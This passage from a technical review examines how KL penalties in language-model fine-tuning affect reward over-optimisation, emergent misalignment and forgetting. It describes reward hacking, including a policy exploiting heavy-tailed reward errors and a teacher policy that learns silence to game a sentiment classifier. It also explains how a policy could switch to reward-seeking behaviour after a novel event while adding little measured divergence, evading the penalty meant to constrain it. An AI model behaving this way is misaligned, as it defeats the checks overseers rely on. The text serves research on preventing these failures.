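where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain grows with the square root of the KL until the data run out of information, and further divergence then adds nothing to the bound. If every response were relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons would support about 7 nats and 300,000 would support about 13. Five hundred times as much data doesn't even double the useful divergence.

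Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the best gold score on the best-of-n curve closely followed √(log M) (R² = 0.992). Log M fitted nearly as well (R² = 0.990), and slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, the tests favoured the square root.

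Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the sampled responses to approximate the optimum of the penalised objective. But they didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning, and reweighting 8,192 samples can't produce a KL above 9 nats. Gao's team found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a developer can't use 7 or 13 nats as a target for a training run. The right β depends on the reward model's training data, and a setting copied from another project may let the policy move much further from the reference model than the data justify.

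True reward can depend on the path training takes as well as on the strength of the penalty. For example, the reference resets described earlier gave higher true reward than a lower β at about the same reward-model score.

### When reward errors have a heavy tail

Curves like these describe averages. A policy can also stay close to the reference model on average while behaving very differently in a small fraction of its responses. Suppose it gives 1% of its probability to a response that the reference model would write once in a billion attempts and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its sequence KL is

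0.01 · log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · log 0.99 = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats

At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.015, so the change increases the penalised objective if the reward model overrates that response by more than about 1.5 units.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when this problem becomes unlimited. They write the measured reward as true quality plus an error. Whether the problem is unlimited depends on the reward's *tail*, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare under the reference model. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential, as with incomes and stock-market losses.

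The table shows their construction for a heavy tail and a light tail. In each row, the policy shifts just enough probability to responses with false rewards above a threshold t to raise its average reward by about 10 or more. A response from the reference model has a false reward above t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | Share of responses shifted | KL with the heavy tail, in nats | KL with the light tail, in nats |
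|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same false reward at ever lower divergence by hacking less often but more extremely. With the light tail, the divergence stays near 10 nats, because more extreme responses are so much rarer under the reference model that producing them less often doesn't lower it. The theorem shows that for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, it can't improve much at such a small KL, so nearly all of the measured gain is false.

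The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because a heavy-tailed reward makes its normalising constant infinite. No optimal policy exists, however large β is.

Under other conditions, even a weak penalty is enough. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

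To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores for random token strings were ambiguous. They also searched adversarially for strings that Starling scores highly. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that a policy writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out one that is easier to exploit.

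If reward models have light tails, the reassuring theorem would rule out the over-optimisation that Gao's team measured. Kwa and colleagues think the theorem's independence assumption fails. In one of their examples, the reward is accurate for very good and very bad responses but noisy for ordinary ones. Every tail is light and the errors average zero at each level of quality, but the highest scores still go mostly to ordinary responses with large errors. Real reward models may behave similarly if people dislike the features that produce high errors.

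The catastrophic case also requires the extreme responses to be sampled during training. A run that samples 1,000 responses per step would need about a million steps to produce a one-in-a-billion response once. It could produce one sooner if the reward rose gradually toward the extreme responses, because each update would make the next exploit more likely. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the low-KL policies in their proof are only one of many families that score well.

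A bounded reward prevents hacking from raising the average reward without limit. If a checker gives at most 1 for a correct answer, hacking 1% of responses can add no more than 0.01 to the average. Clipping an unbounded reward has the same effect, but it can discard important information. In one of their examples, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

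### When the reference model only imitates people

The problem in the table comes from the reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) identifies another that comes from the reference model and remains even when rewards are bounded. A pretrained model predicts what people would write. Pretraining keeps KL(people || reference) small and the penalty keeps KL(policy || reference) small, but keeping both small does not limit KL(policy || people).

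For example, suppose people never take a certain action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 0.1% because its data can't rule the action out. The reference still imitates people very well, with a KL(people || reference) of 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the reference exactly has a penalty of zero, but KL(policy || people) is infinite because the policy takes the action once in a thousand times.

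Their main theorem concerns a more serious version, with an idealised Bayesian imitator. This predictor considers every way of behaving that a computer program could describe, gives shorter programs more prior probability, and updates on what people have done. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the people's behaviour well. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues the reward.
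2. The two programs agree on all past data, so no evidence favours one over the other. The second has a lower probability only because it is longer.
3. If the change adds a length of L bits, the imitator must still give the second kind of program a share of at least 2⁻ᴸ.
4. A policy that waits for the event and then pursues the reward therefore has a total KL of at most about L bits, or 0.69 × L nats.

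Switching to the bad behaviour adds to the KL divergence only once, however long the policy continues it. If the imitator assigns a one-in-a-million probability to people starting to behave this way, the switch adds 13.8 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.14 units of reward, too small to outweigh a near-certain gain of 1. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.4, which would prevent the switch. A strong enough penalty can therefore still work, but the strength required depends on how briefly the bad behaviour can be described.

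More training data helps only slightly. It leaves fewer unprecedented events, so the next one available to the policy has a longer description, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They don't recommend replacing KL with another common measure. Under a limit on total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability instead of log-ratios, every action that becomes more likely would be one that maximises reward, even if the reference imitated the people perfectly.

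They tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive each student reply was. A fixed penalty coefficient was hard to tune, because either the penalty stopped constraining the policy once it had found a good strategy, or the policy never learned one. They therefore designed the policy so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

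With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply at a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to continued silence. With 10 nats, the policy moved toward the same behaviour but couldn't always stay silent. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the unmodified Mixtral teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policies and 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat ones.

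A KL budget of 10 nats permits behaviour that the reference model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly respond to a student with silence, so they conclude that the policy differed more from real people than from the model of people. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, silence remained about as common at 10 nats and became more common at 20, although the average KL per token had fallen. They advise developers to monitor the total divergence of a response, because the per-token average can be low even when the policy makes one high-KL switch to bad behaviour and then continues it for many tokens with little additional KL.

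The experiment supports the idea that a policy can incur only a small KL penalty by starting a simple pattern that the reference then predicts will continue. It doesn't test the theorem's most worrying assumption, that strategies for nearly maximal reward have short descriptions and are dangerous. Silence was simple, but not because it maximised reward. The choice of reference also matters. Mixtral's training text presumably included broken and half-empty transcripts, and an instruction-tuned reference might give a silent teacher a much lower probability. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure and that their theorem describes an unrealistic algorithm. They regard that algorithm as the ideal of careful, open-minded prediction, so they expect the problem to grow as models approach it.

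One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic reference. It would give each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the people it imitates, and it would ask a person for help when the models disagree. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy's KL from this reference is never lower than its KL from the people themselves. Nobody has a practical way to compute this reference for a language model, and it would also hold back a system that could do better than people.

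### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* is unwanted drift in a model's general behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may later recommend self-harm in answer to an everyday question. This kind of drift is unrelated to the reward's tail or the length of a program.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty against this problem in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of 5,400 subtly harmful answers. The penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1, measured how far the model's next-token probabilities were from the original model's on the training examples. GPT-4o-mini then judged the answers to unrelated open-ended questions and to held-out questions on the training subject. The table gives the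 percentage of answers it judged harmful.

| Training data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, KL penalty | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty cut harmful answers to unrelated questions by 90 to 92%. It also reduced the share of incoherent answers to those questions from 11–23% to about 2% or less. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. The penalty applied only to the training examples, so its effect on unrelated questions must come from the weights that all answers share.

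The model also learned less from the data, giving 31 to 62% fewer harmful answers in the training subject. That is welcome when the data are harmful, but the penalty can also limit learning from harmless data. Kaczér and colleagues showed this with an arithmetic task that changes the meanings of the symbols, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0 to 1%, the same as before training. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, which was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without. The penalty seems to obstruct a task mainly when the right answer contradicts a confident prediction of the reference model.

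Part of the protection may come from the penalised run learning less. One way to test this would be to stop an unpenalised run when it gives as many harmful answers in the training subject as the penalised one, then count its harmful answers in other subjects. The figures above come from single runs with one coefficient, so they can't establish how much of the protection comes from learning less.

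Another defence, mixing in 5% of ordinary instruction-following examples, worked better overall. The team chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. This reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average and left both the narrow behaviour and the altered arithmetic intact. However, 11 to 15% of the answers to unrelated questions were incoherent, far more than with the KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that the protection from a KL penalty is fragile, because broad misalignment appears after only a little further training without the penalty.

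Reinforcement learning may behave differently, because the policy generates its own training text and the penalty applies to whatever it generates from the training prompts. The team's one reinforcement learning experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with β at 0.1. The team measured only accuracy, so the experiment shows how much the penalty reduced accuracy but not how much misalignment it would prevent.

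## Whether the penalty preserves earlier capabilities

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others. InstructGPT's developers saw scores on public benchmarks fall during reinforcement learning, even though their training included a KL penalty. The case for using the penalty against forgetting is that a model forgets more as its KL divergence from the starting model grows, and that penalising this divergence reduces forgetting. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but the evidence for the second is much weaker, mainly because reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards often causes little forgetting even with β at zero.

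### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on four tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, on picking up a can in a simulator. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new-task accuracy and old-task scores. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small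 gain came with a large loss on the old tasks.

The team then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method had produced the model. This required far more runs than were practical with language models, so they used a toy problem. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different output distributions were perfectly accurate, as in most language tasks. The team then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. Using about 500 trained networks and checkpoints per method, they fitted a quadratic curve to each candidate predictor. The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve explained.

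| Change from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Internal activations (L2 distance) | 0.55 |
| Weights, total absolute change | 0.34 |

Both divergences use only inputs from the new task, so a developer can monitor them without data from earlier training. Runs with different methods and training labels fell on the same curve, which suggests that the method matters mostly because of the divergence it produces. For the language models, the forward-KL fit was looser, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy. They say they can't yet explain why a shift on the new task damages performance on old ones.

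Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker link. They trained four instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forward KL and the drop in performance on other tasks was only 0.52 (R² = 0.27). Llama-3.2-1B reached a KL of 70.6 after GRPO training on Countdown but lost nothing on other tasks, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points after supervised training on MMLU with a KL of only 3.0. KL was many times higher on Countdown than on MMLU for every method, so pooling the tasks probably weakens the correlation. But even within a single task, a higher KL did not always accompany a larger drop. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on MMLU, it lost 34.6 points with one supervised method, at a KL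 of 39.3, and 28.9 points with another, at a KL of 48.4.

A third set of measurements concerns skills that a model gained through reinforcement learning and then lost. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Mistral and Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters for safety. They then fine-tuned the models on the school maths problems in GSM8K without a penalty, varying the learning rate and the length of training. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the models moved away from their safety-trained versions, though larger models lost less. Helpfulness dropped in all the models at around 0.3 nats per token, or 60 nats over a 200-token response, which makes 0.3 a useful warning level for similar training. The results don't show that a penalty strong enough to keep the divergence below 0.3 would have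 kept the models helpful.

### Low drift without a penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues set β to zero in all their reinforcement learning on language models and robots, though one version of GRPO in their toy problem used a β of 0.1. Something other than the KL penalty must have kept the language model and robot policies close to their starting points. The team credits on-policy sampling, because a policy can only reinforce responses it already produces, while a fixed dataset can pull it toward text it would hardly ever write.

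They tested this explanation on the chemistry questions with four training methods. GRPO trained the model on its own right and wrong answers, and a simpler on-policy method trained it only on its own right answers. Supervised fine-tuning used right answers from another model, and SimPO used both right and wrong answers from outside sources. The model forgot less under the two on-policy methods and reached the same accuracy with much less divergence. Training on wrong answers made little difference.

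The toy problem allowed a stricter test, because the team could calculate which perfectly accurate distribution was closest to the original network's. That distribution is again the filtered model, the original with its wrong answers removed. Supervised training on labels drawn from it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so in that setting reinforcement learning protected earlier capabilities only by tending to stay close to the original network.

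*RL's Razor* includes a theorem about this tendency. It treats training with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty as a repeated procedure:

1. Take the current policy's distribution and remove the wrong responses.
2. Fit the policy to what remains, as closely as the available policies allow.
3. Repeat from the new policy.

Under the theorem's conditions, this ends at the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. The theorem requires a finite number of possible responses and at least one available policy that is always correct. The policies must also form an exponential family, meaning that their log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family.

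Each fit in step 2 must also be exact, or the errors across all the fits must have a finite sum. Ordinary policy-gradient training takes only a small step toward the fit before sampling again, which can change the result. In the earlier three-response example, the reference model gives the wrong answer A a probability of 0.70 and the right answers B and C probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose the three logits are trained directly, with many tiny, noise-free gradient steps and no penalty. Each right answer's logit rises at a rate proportional to its current probability, so B's probability grows relative to C's.

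| Policy with 99% accuracy | B | C | Reverse KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the reference model | 0.825 | 0.165 | 1.14 |
| Reached by small gradient steps | 0.974 | 0.016 | 1.26 |

The theorem would poorly predict how often this policy gives answer C, which has become ten times rarer than it needed to be. But the policy's total divergence is only about a tenth above the minimum, so the broader claim that reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point still holds in this example.

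One of the supervised methods that Chen and colleagues tested caused much more forgetting than the toy result suggests it should. It sampled five responses per prompt from the initial model and trained on the correct ones, which are samples from the filtered model. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points after training on MMLU with this method, but only 0.3 points with GRPO. The supervised method also moved the model further from where it started, even though its training data came from a nearby distribution. GRPO's forward KL was 4.1, about a tenth of the supervised method's.

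Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports the same failure even when the training data initially came from the model itself. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered samples, and instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. They suggest that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's full distribution, so training on it changes the weights, and the remaining data then come from an earlier version of the model. The toy network had only ten labels to choose from, so its samples could represent the filtered distribution well, but five responses per prompt can't do the same for a language model.

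Fresh samples largely prevent forgetting. When Chen and colleagues regenerated the supervised data at the start of every epoch, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on IFEval and MMLU, with little or no forgetting.

### Tests of the penalty itself

Chen and colleagues also ran the most direct test of the penalty in reinforcement learning. Their standard GRPO runs used a β of 0.05, with the initial model as the reference. The table compares these runs with supervised fine-tuning on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. "Loss" is the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests, so a negative loss is an improvement. Figures are in percentage points.

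| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

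When the team repeated the GRPO runs without the penalty (β = 0), gains and losses were similar for every model and task except the Llama models trained on IFEval. The penalty therefore can't be the main reason that GRPO forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. The experiments provide little evidence on whether the penalty would help in a run that does cause serious forgetting, because most of the runs had almost no forgetting to prevent. The exception is relevant here because the Llama models trained on IFEval also had the largest losses under GRPO with the penalty.

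Reinforcement learning can cause a model to forget more when the new task is far from what the model already does. Chen and colleagues simulated this with a policy that had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training with reverse KL moved the second peak to its target and left the first almost unchanged. As they increased the distance to the target, the old peak began to lose probability. Comparing β values on a real task far from what the model already does would be more informative than another comparison on Countdown.

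Other work on reinforcement learning supports the ablation's result. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lai's team concluded that explicit KL penalties weren't the main cause and credited an implicit regularising effect of reward-guided updates. Chen and colleagues dispute the part of this explanation that depends on how GRPO calculates advantages, because they got similarly low forgetting in most settings from REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the raw reward. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with GRPO on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, with β set to zero. Afterwards, it scored above the original model in every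 category they tested, including logic and general knowledge, which it had not been trained on.

A penalty can help more in supervised fine-tuning, which causes more forgetting. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) added a reverse-KL penalty toward the original model while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on worked solutions to questions about financial reports (FinQA) or science. The last column averages scores on five benchmarks of earlier abilities, and all scores are in percent.

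| New task | KL coefficient | New-task accuracy | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 78.0 |
| FinQA | 0 | 73.4 | 23.6 |
| FinQA | 0.001 | 73.4 | 23.2 |
| FinQA | 0.01 | 71.3 | 21.3 |
| FinQA | 0.1 | 66.0 | 10.6 |
| Science | 0.001 | 81.7 | 62.5 |
| Science | 0.01 | 79.7 | 60.1 |
| Science | 0.1 | 75.9 | 64.3 |

On FinQA, the two weaker penalties preserved none of the model's earlier abilities. At a coefficient of 0.1, the model was worse at both the new task and the old ones, and its programming score fell to zero, compared with 24.4% without a penalty. Chavan and colleagues conclude that KL regularisation doesn't prevent forgetting, but the science results don't establish this, because that comparison has no run with a coefficient of zero. Elsewhere in the paper, unpenalised fine-tuning on science lowered the average for earlier abilities by 25.5 points,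 from 81.0 to 55.5, while the penalised runs lost 14 to 18 points. The comparison is rough because the two evaluations gave the original model different scores, but the penalty may have helped.

One likely reason for the failure on FinQA is that the penalty applied only to the text of the training examples. Keeping the model's next-token probabilities close to the original's within financial calculations it didn't write does little to control what it writes when asked for a program. This doesn't explain why the strongest penalty caused extra damage. The penalty doesn't always fail in supervised training, however. In the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues described earlier, a penalty with the same coefficient of 0.1 cut harmful answers to unrelated questions by about 90%. But that result measures only harmful answers, and a model can stay harmless while losing its ability to write code.

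### Rehearsing and restoring earlier behaviour

A more direct way to preserve an ability is to keep training on it. InstructGPT's developers reported that mixing pretraining text into the updates worked better than raising β. A larger β restrains the policy on the current prompts, where the developers want it to change, and protects other behaviour only indirectly. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material and leaves the policy freer to change on the current prompts. But this method requires the pretraining data, which companies seldom release with their models.

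Thinking Machines Lab faced this problem when it adapted Qwen3-8B to answer questions about the company's internal documents. To substitute for the missing data, its researchers had the original Qwen3-8B answer a broad set of chat prompts and mixed those answers with the documents. When chat data made up at least 30% of the mixture, the model kept most of its ability to follow instructions, but no mixture preserved all of it. Restricting the updates to low-rank adapters didn't solve the problem either, and the model learned less about the documents.

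They then added a separate stage of on-policy distillation to restore the lost behaviour, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and the chat prompts as the input. Each token's advantage was its own negative log-ratio, which amounts to the KL penalty with k1 in the reward and no task reward. The researchers note that existing code for KL-penalised reinforcement learning needs only a one-line change to swap the reference model.

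| Model | Questions about internal documents | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the mixed training had lost, and it also improved the model's knowledge of the documents. The penalty usually applies to the same prompts and responses as the new task, so the two compete. Here the model was trained back toward the original afterward, on chat prompts, so this stage was less likely to undo what the model had learned from the documents. The researchers suggest alternating between the two stages whenever a model has to learn something new.

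However, the restoration stage started from a model that had lost only six points. Chavan and colleagues tested a similar repair method, ReInvoke, on Qwen3-8B models that had lost far more. Performance on earlier abilities is again measured as the average score on five benchmarks, where the original model scored 81.0%.

| Fine-tuning task | Earlier abilities, before repair | After repair | New task, before repair | After repair |
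|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 55.5 | 70.3 | 77.6 | 68.4 |
| FinQA | 23.7 | 22.5 | 72.3 | 72.2 |
| Pathology | 34.7 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 77.6 |
| Medicine | 36.3 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 71.6 |

The repair worked well on the two medical tasks but did not help on FinQA, where the damage was worst. It also erased about half of the model's gain on science, where the original model had scored 60.2%. Planning to fix forgetting afterward is therefore risky, at least when supervised fine-tuning does this much damage.

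Chavan and colleagues' own method, Subspace Tuning, constrains the weights instead of the outputs. It splits each weight matrix into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along them. Before applying an update, it removes every component that involves the strongest 99% of these directions. Over the four tasks in the table, models averaged 79.6% on earlier abilities after Subspace Tuning and 37.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, with almost the same average accuracy on the new tasks (75.7% and 75.8%). Subspace Tuning also left the models two to four times closer to the original in KL on general text. Low divergence and good retention occurred together here, as *RL's Razor* would predict, although adding the divergence to the loss had achieved neither on FinQA.

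Sabbaghi and colleagues try to make a skill more durable before any later training takes place. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), considers every policy within a certain KL divergence of the current one and maximises the lowest expected reward among them. In practice, this replaces the expected reward with

−λ · log E[exp(−r/λ)]

where a smaller λ gives bad responses more weight. At λ = 0.5, a policy that earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise has a value of 0.75. A policy that always earns 0.8 has a value of 0.8, so FRPO prefers it despite its lower average. The team trained models on mathematics with FRPO or GRPO and then fine-tuned them to write code. Accuracy on MATH was 22% higher for the models that had started with FRPO. KL divergence has a different job here from the one it has in the usual penalty. It describes how far some future developer might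 move the model, and the training prepares for that movement instead of resisting it.

### Teachers that have seen the answer

The success of on-policy distillation has led researchers to try *self-distillation*, a variant that needs no earlier checkpoint. The teacher is a copy of the model that receives extra information, such as a correct solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing that information. Because the student trains on its own text, one might expect it to forget as little as it does under reinforcement learning.

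Wang and colleagues found otherwise when they compared a method of this kind, SDPO, with GRPO on the four-task sequence described above. After the mathematics stage, SDPO with a frozen teacher had raised accuracy on the AIME competition problems from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its AIME accuracy had fallen to 34.4%, and its accuracy on tool use was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. When the teacher's weights instead moved 5% of the way toward the student's at every step, the model collapsed after the third task and its scores stayed near zero.

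They explain the difference with an exact formula. Among all policies with a given success rate, the one closest to the original model multiplies the probabilities of all right answers by one factor and those of all wrong answers by another. A teacher that has seen a particular solution will usually favour that solution over equally good ones. A student that copies this teacher then has a larger reverse KL from the original model than the closest policy with the same success rate, and the difference equals the student's KL from that closest policy.

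In the three-response example, suppose the teacher has seen a solution that uses the rare method C, and answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. It is right 90% of the time, and its reverse KL from the original model is 1.93 nats. The policy closest to the original model with the same accuracy has probabilities of 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15, and its KL is 0.79 nats. Copying the teacher therefore adds 1.14 nats of divergence with no gain in accuracy. The extra divergence could be worthwhile if C were a better method, but it also arises if the teacher has only picked up a habit of formatting or phrasing.

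The experiment doesn't show how much of the forgetting comes from this effect, because SDPO used ten times GRPO's learning rate, which could by itself cause more drift and more interference between tasks. But there is independent evidence of harm from privileged information. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* reports relative drops of up to 17% in the accuracy of Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models on competition mathematics after this kind of training.

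SDPO also differs from the restoration stage at Thinking Machines Lab because its teacher receives information that the student does not. In the restoration stage, both received exactly the same prompt. A frozen copy of an earlier model can anchor the policy to its old behaviour only while the copy answers as the earlier model would have. When the copy is also given the solution, its predictions change and become more confident, even though its weights are the same.

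## Limiting the penalty to certain tokens, responses or prompts

The usual penalty covers every token of every response, but only on the prompts in the current training run. Critics object that penalizing every token holds back changes the training is meant to produce, such as a correction at the one step where a solution goes wrong. They also object that penalizing only on the training prompts lets the policy lose abilities those prompts don't use. Several teams have therefore tried weakening the penalty at certain tokens, restricting it to correct responses, or moving it to other prompts.

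### Tokens where the reference model is unsure

The tokens that decide the answer are easy to identify in long addition. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter model with GPT-2's architecture to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step. In tests that paired a number of a given length with one as long or shorter, the model got every sum right at seven digits, 69% at eight and none at nine. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit sums, with a reward of 1 for a correct result.

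The model usually failed on eight-digit numbers by dropping a digit as it copied the number from one line to the next. After the seventh digit it should write a comma and continue, but in its earlier training the list had always ended with a bracket by that point. Vassoyan and colleagues call such a token *critical*. The model is much less certain there than elsewhere, and a wrong choice almost always ruins the answer.

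Their remedy multiplies the penalty at each token by a weight that depends on how certain the reference model is in that context:

w(c) = [(H_max − H(c)) / H_max]^m

Here H(c) is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, H_max is the highest entropy possible with that vocabulary, and m is an exponent. The quantity in square brackets is 1 when the reference model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it gives every token equal probability.

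For the seven-digit model, this certainty was on average 0.13 lower at critical tokens than elsewhere. If it is close to 1 elsewhere, it is about 0.87 at critical tokens. With m at 150, as in the main experiment, the weight at critical tokens would then be around 10⁻⁹, which removes almost all of the penalty there. A token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty.

With a KL coefficient of 5, the weighted penalty clearly outperformed the standard one on eight-digit sums. The probability of the right choice at critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas under the standard penalty it often fell back to its starting level. The large coefficient probably explains this difference. Raising a token's probability from 0.5 to nearly 1 produces a log-ratio of 0.69 nats. Multiplied by 5, this gives a penalty of about 3.5, which far exceeds the reward for a correct answer if the code adds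 up the reward and the penalty in the same way.

In a further comparison, averaged over nine random seeds, exponents from 10 to 500 gave only slightly better results than the standard penalty, with wide error margins. Performance collapsed at an exponent of 10,000, where even a token with a certainty of 0.999 has a weight of only 0.00005, so hardly any penalty remains. A uniform penalty with a much smaller coefficient would be a useful comparison, because it would also have freed the critical tokens.

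The weighting also doesn't help correct the reference model's confident mistakes. If the reference model gives the right token a probability of 0.001 and is nearly certain of a wrong one, switching to the right token incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats at almost full weight. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't address overconfidence. It removes the penalty where the reference model already gives the right token a fair chance, which is where the penalty for a correction was already smallest.

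### Weights based on entropy or covariance

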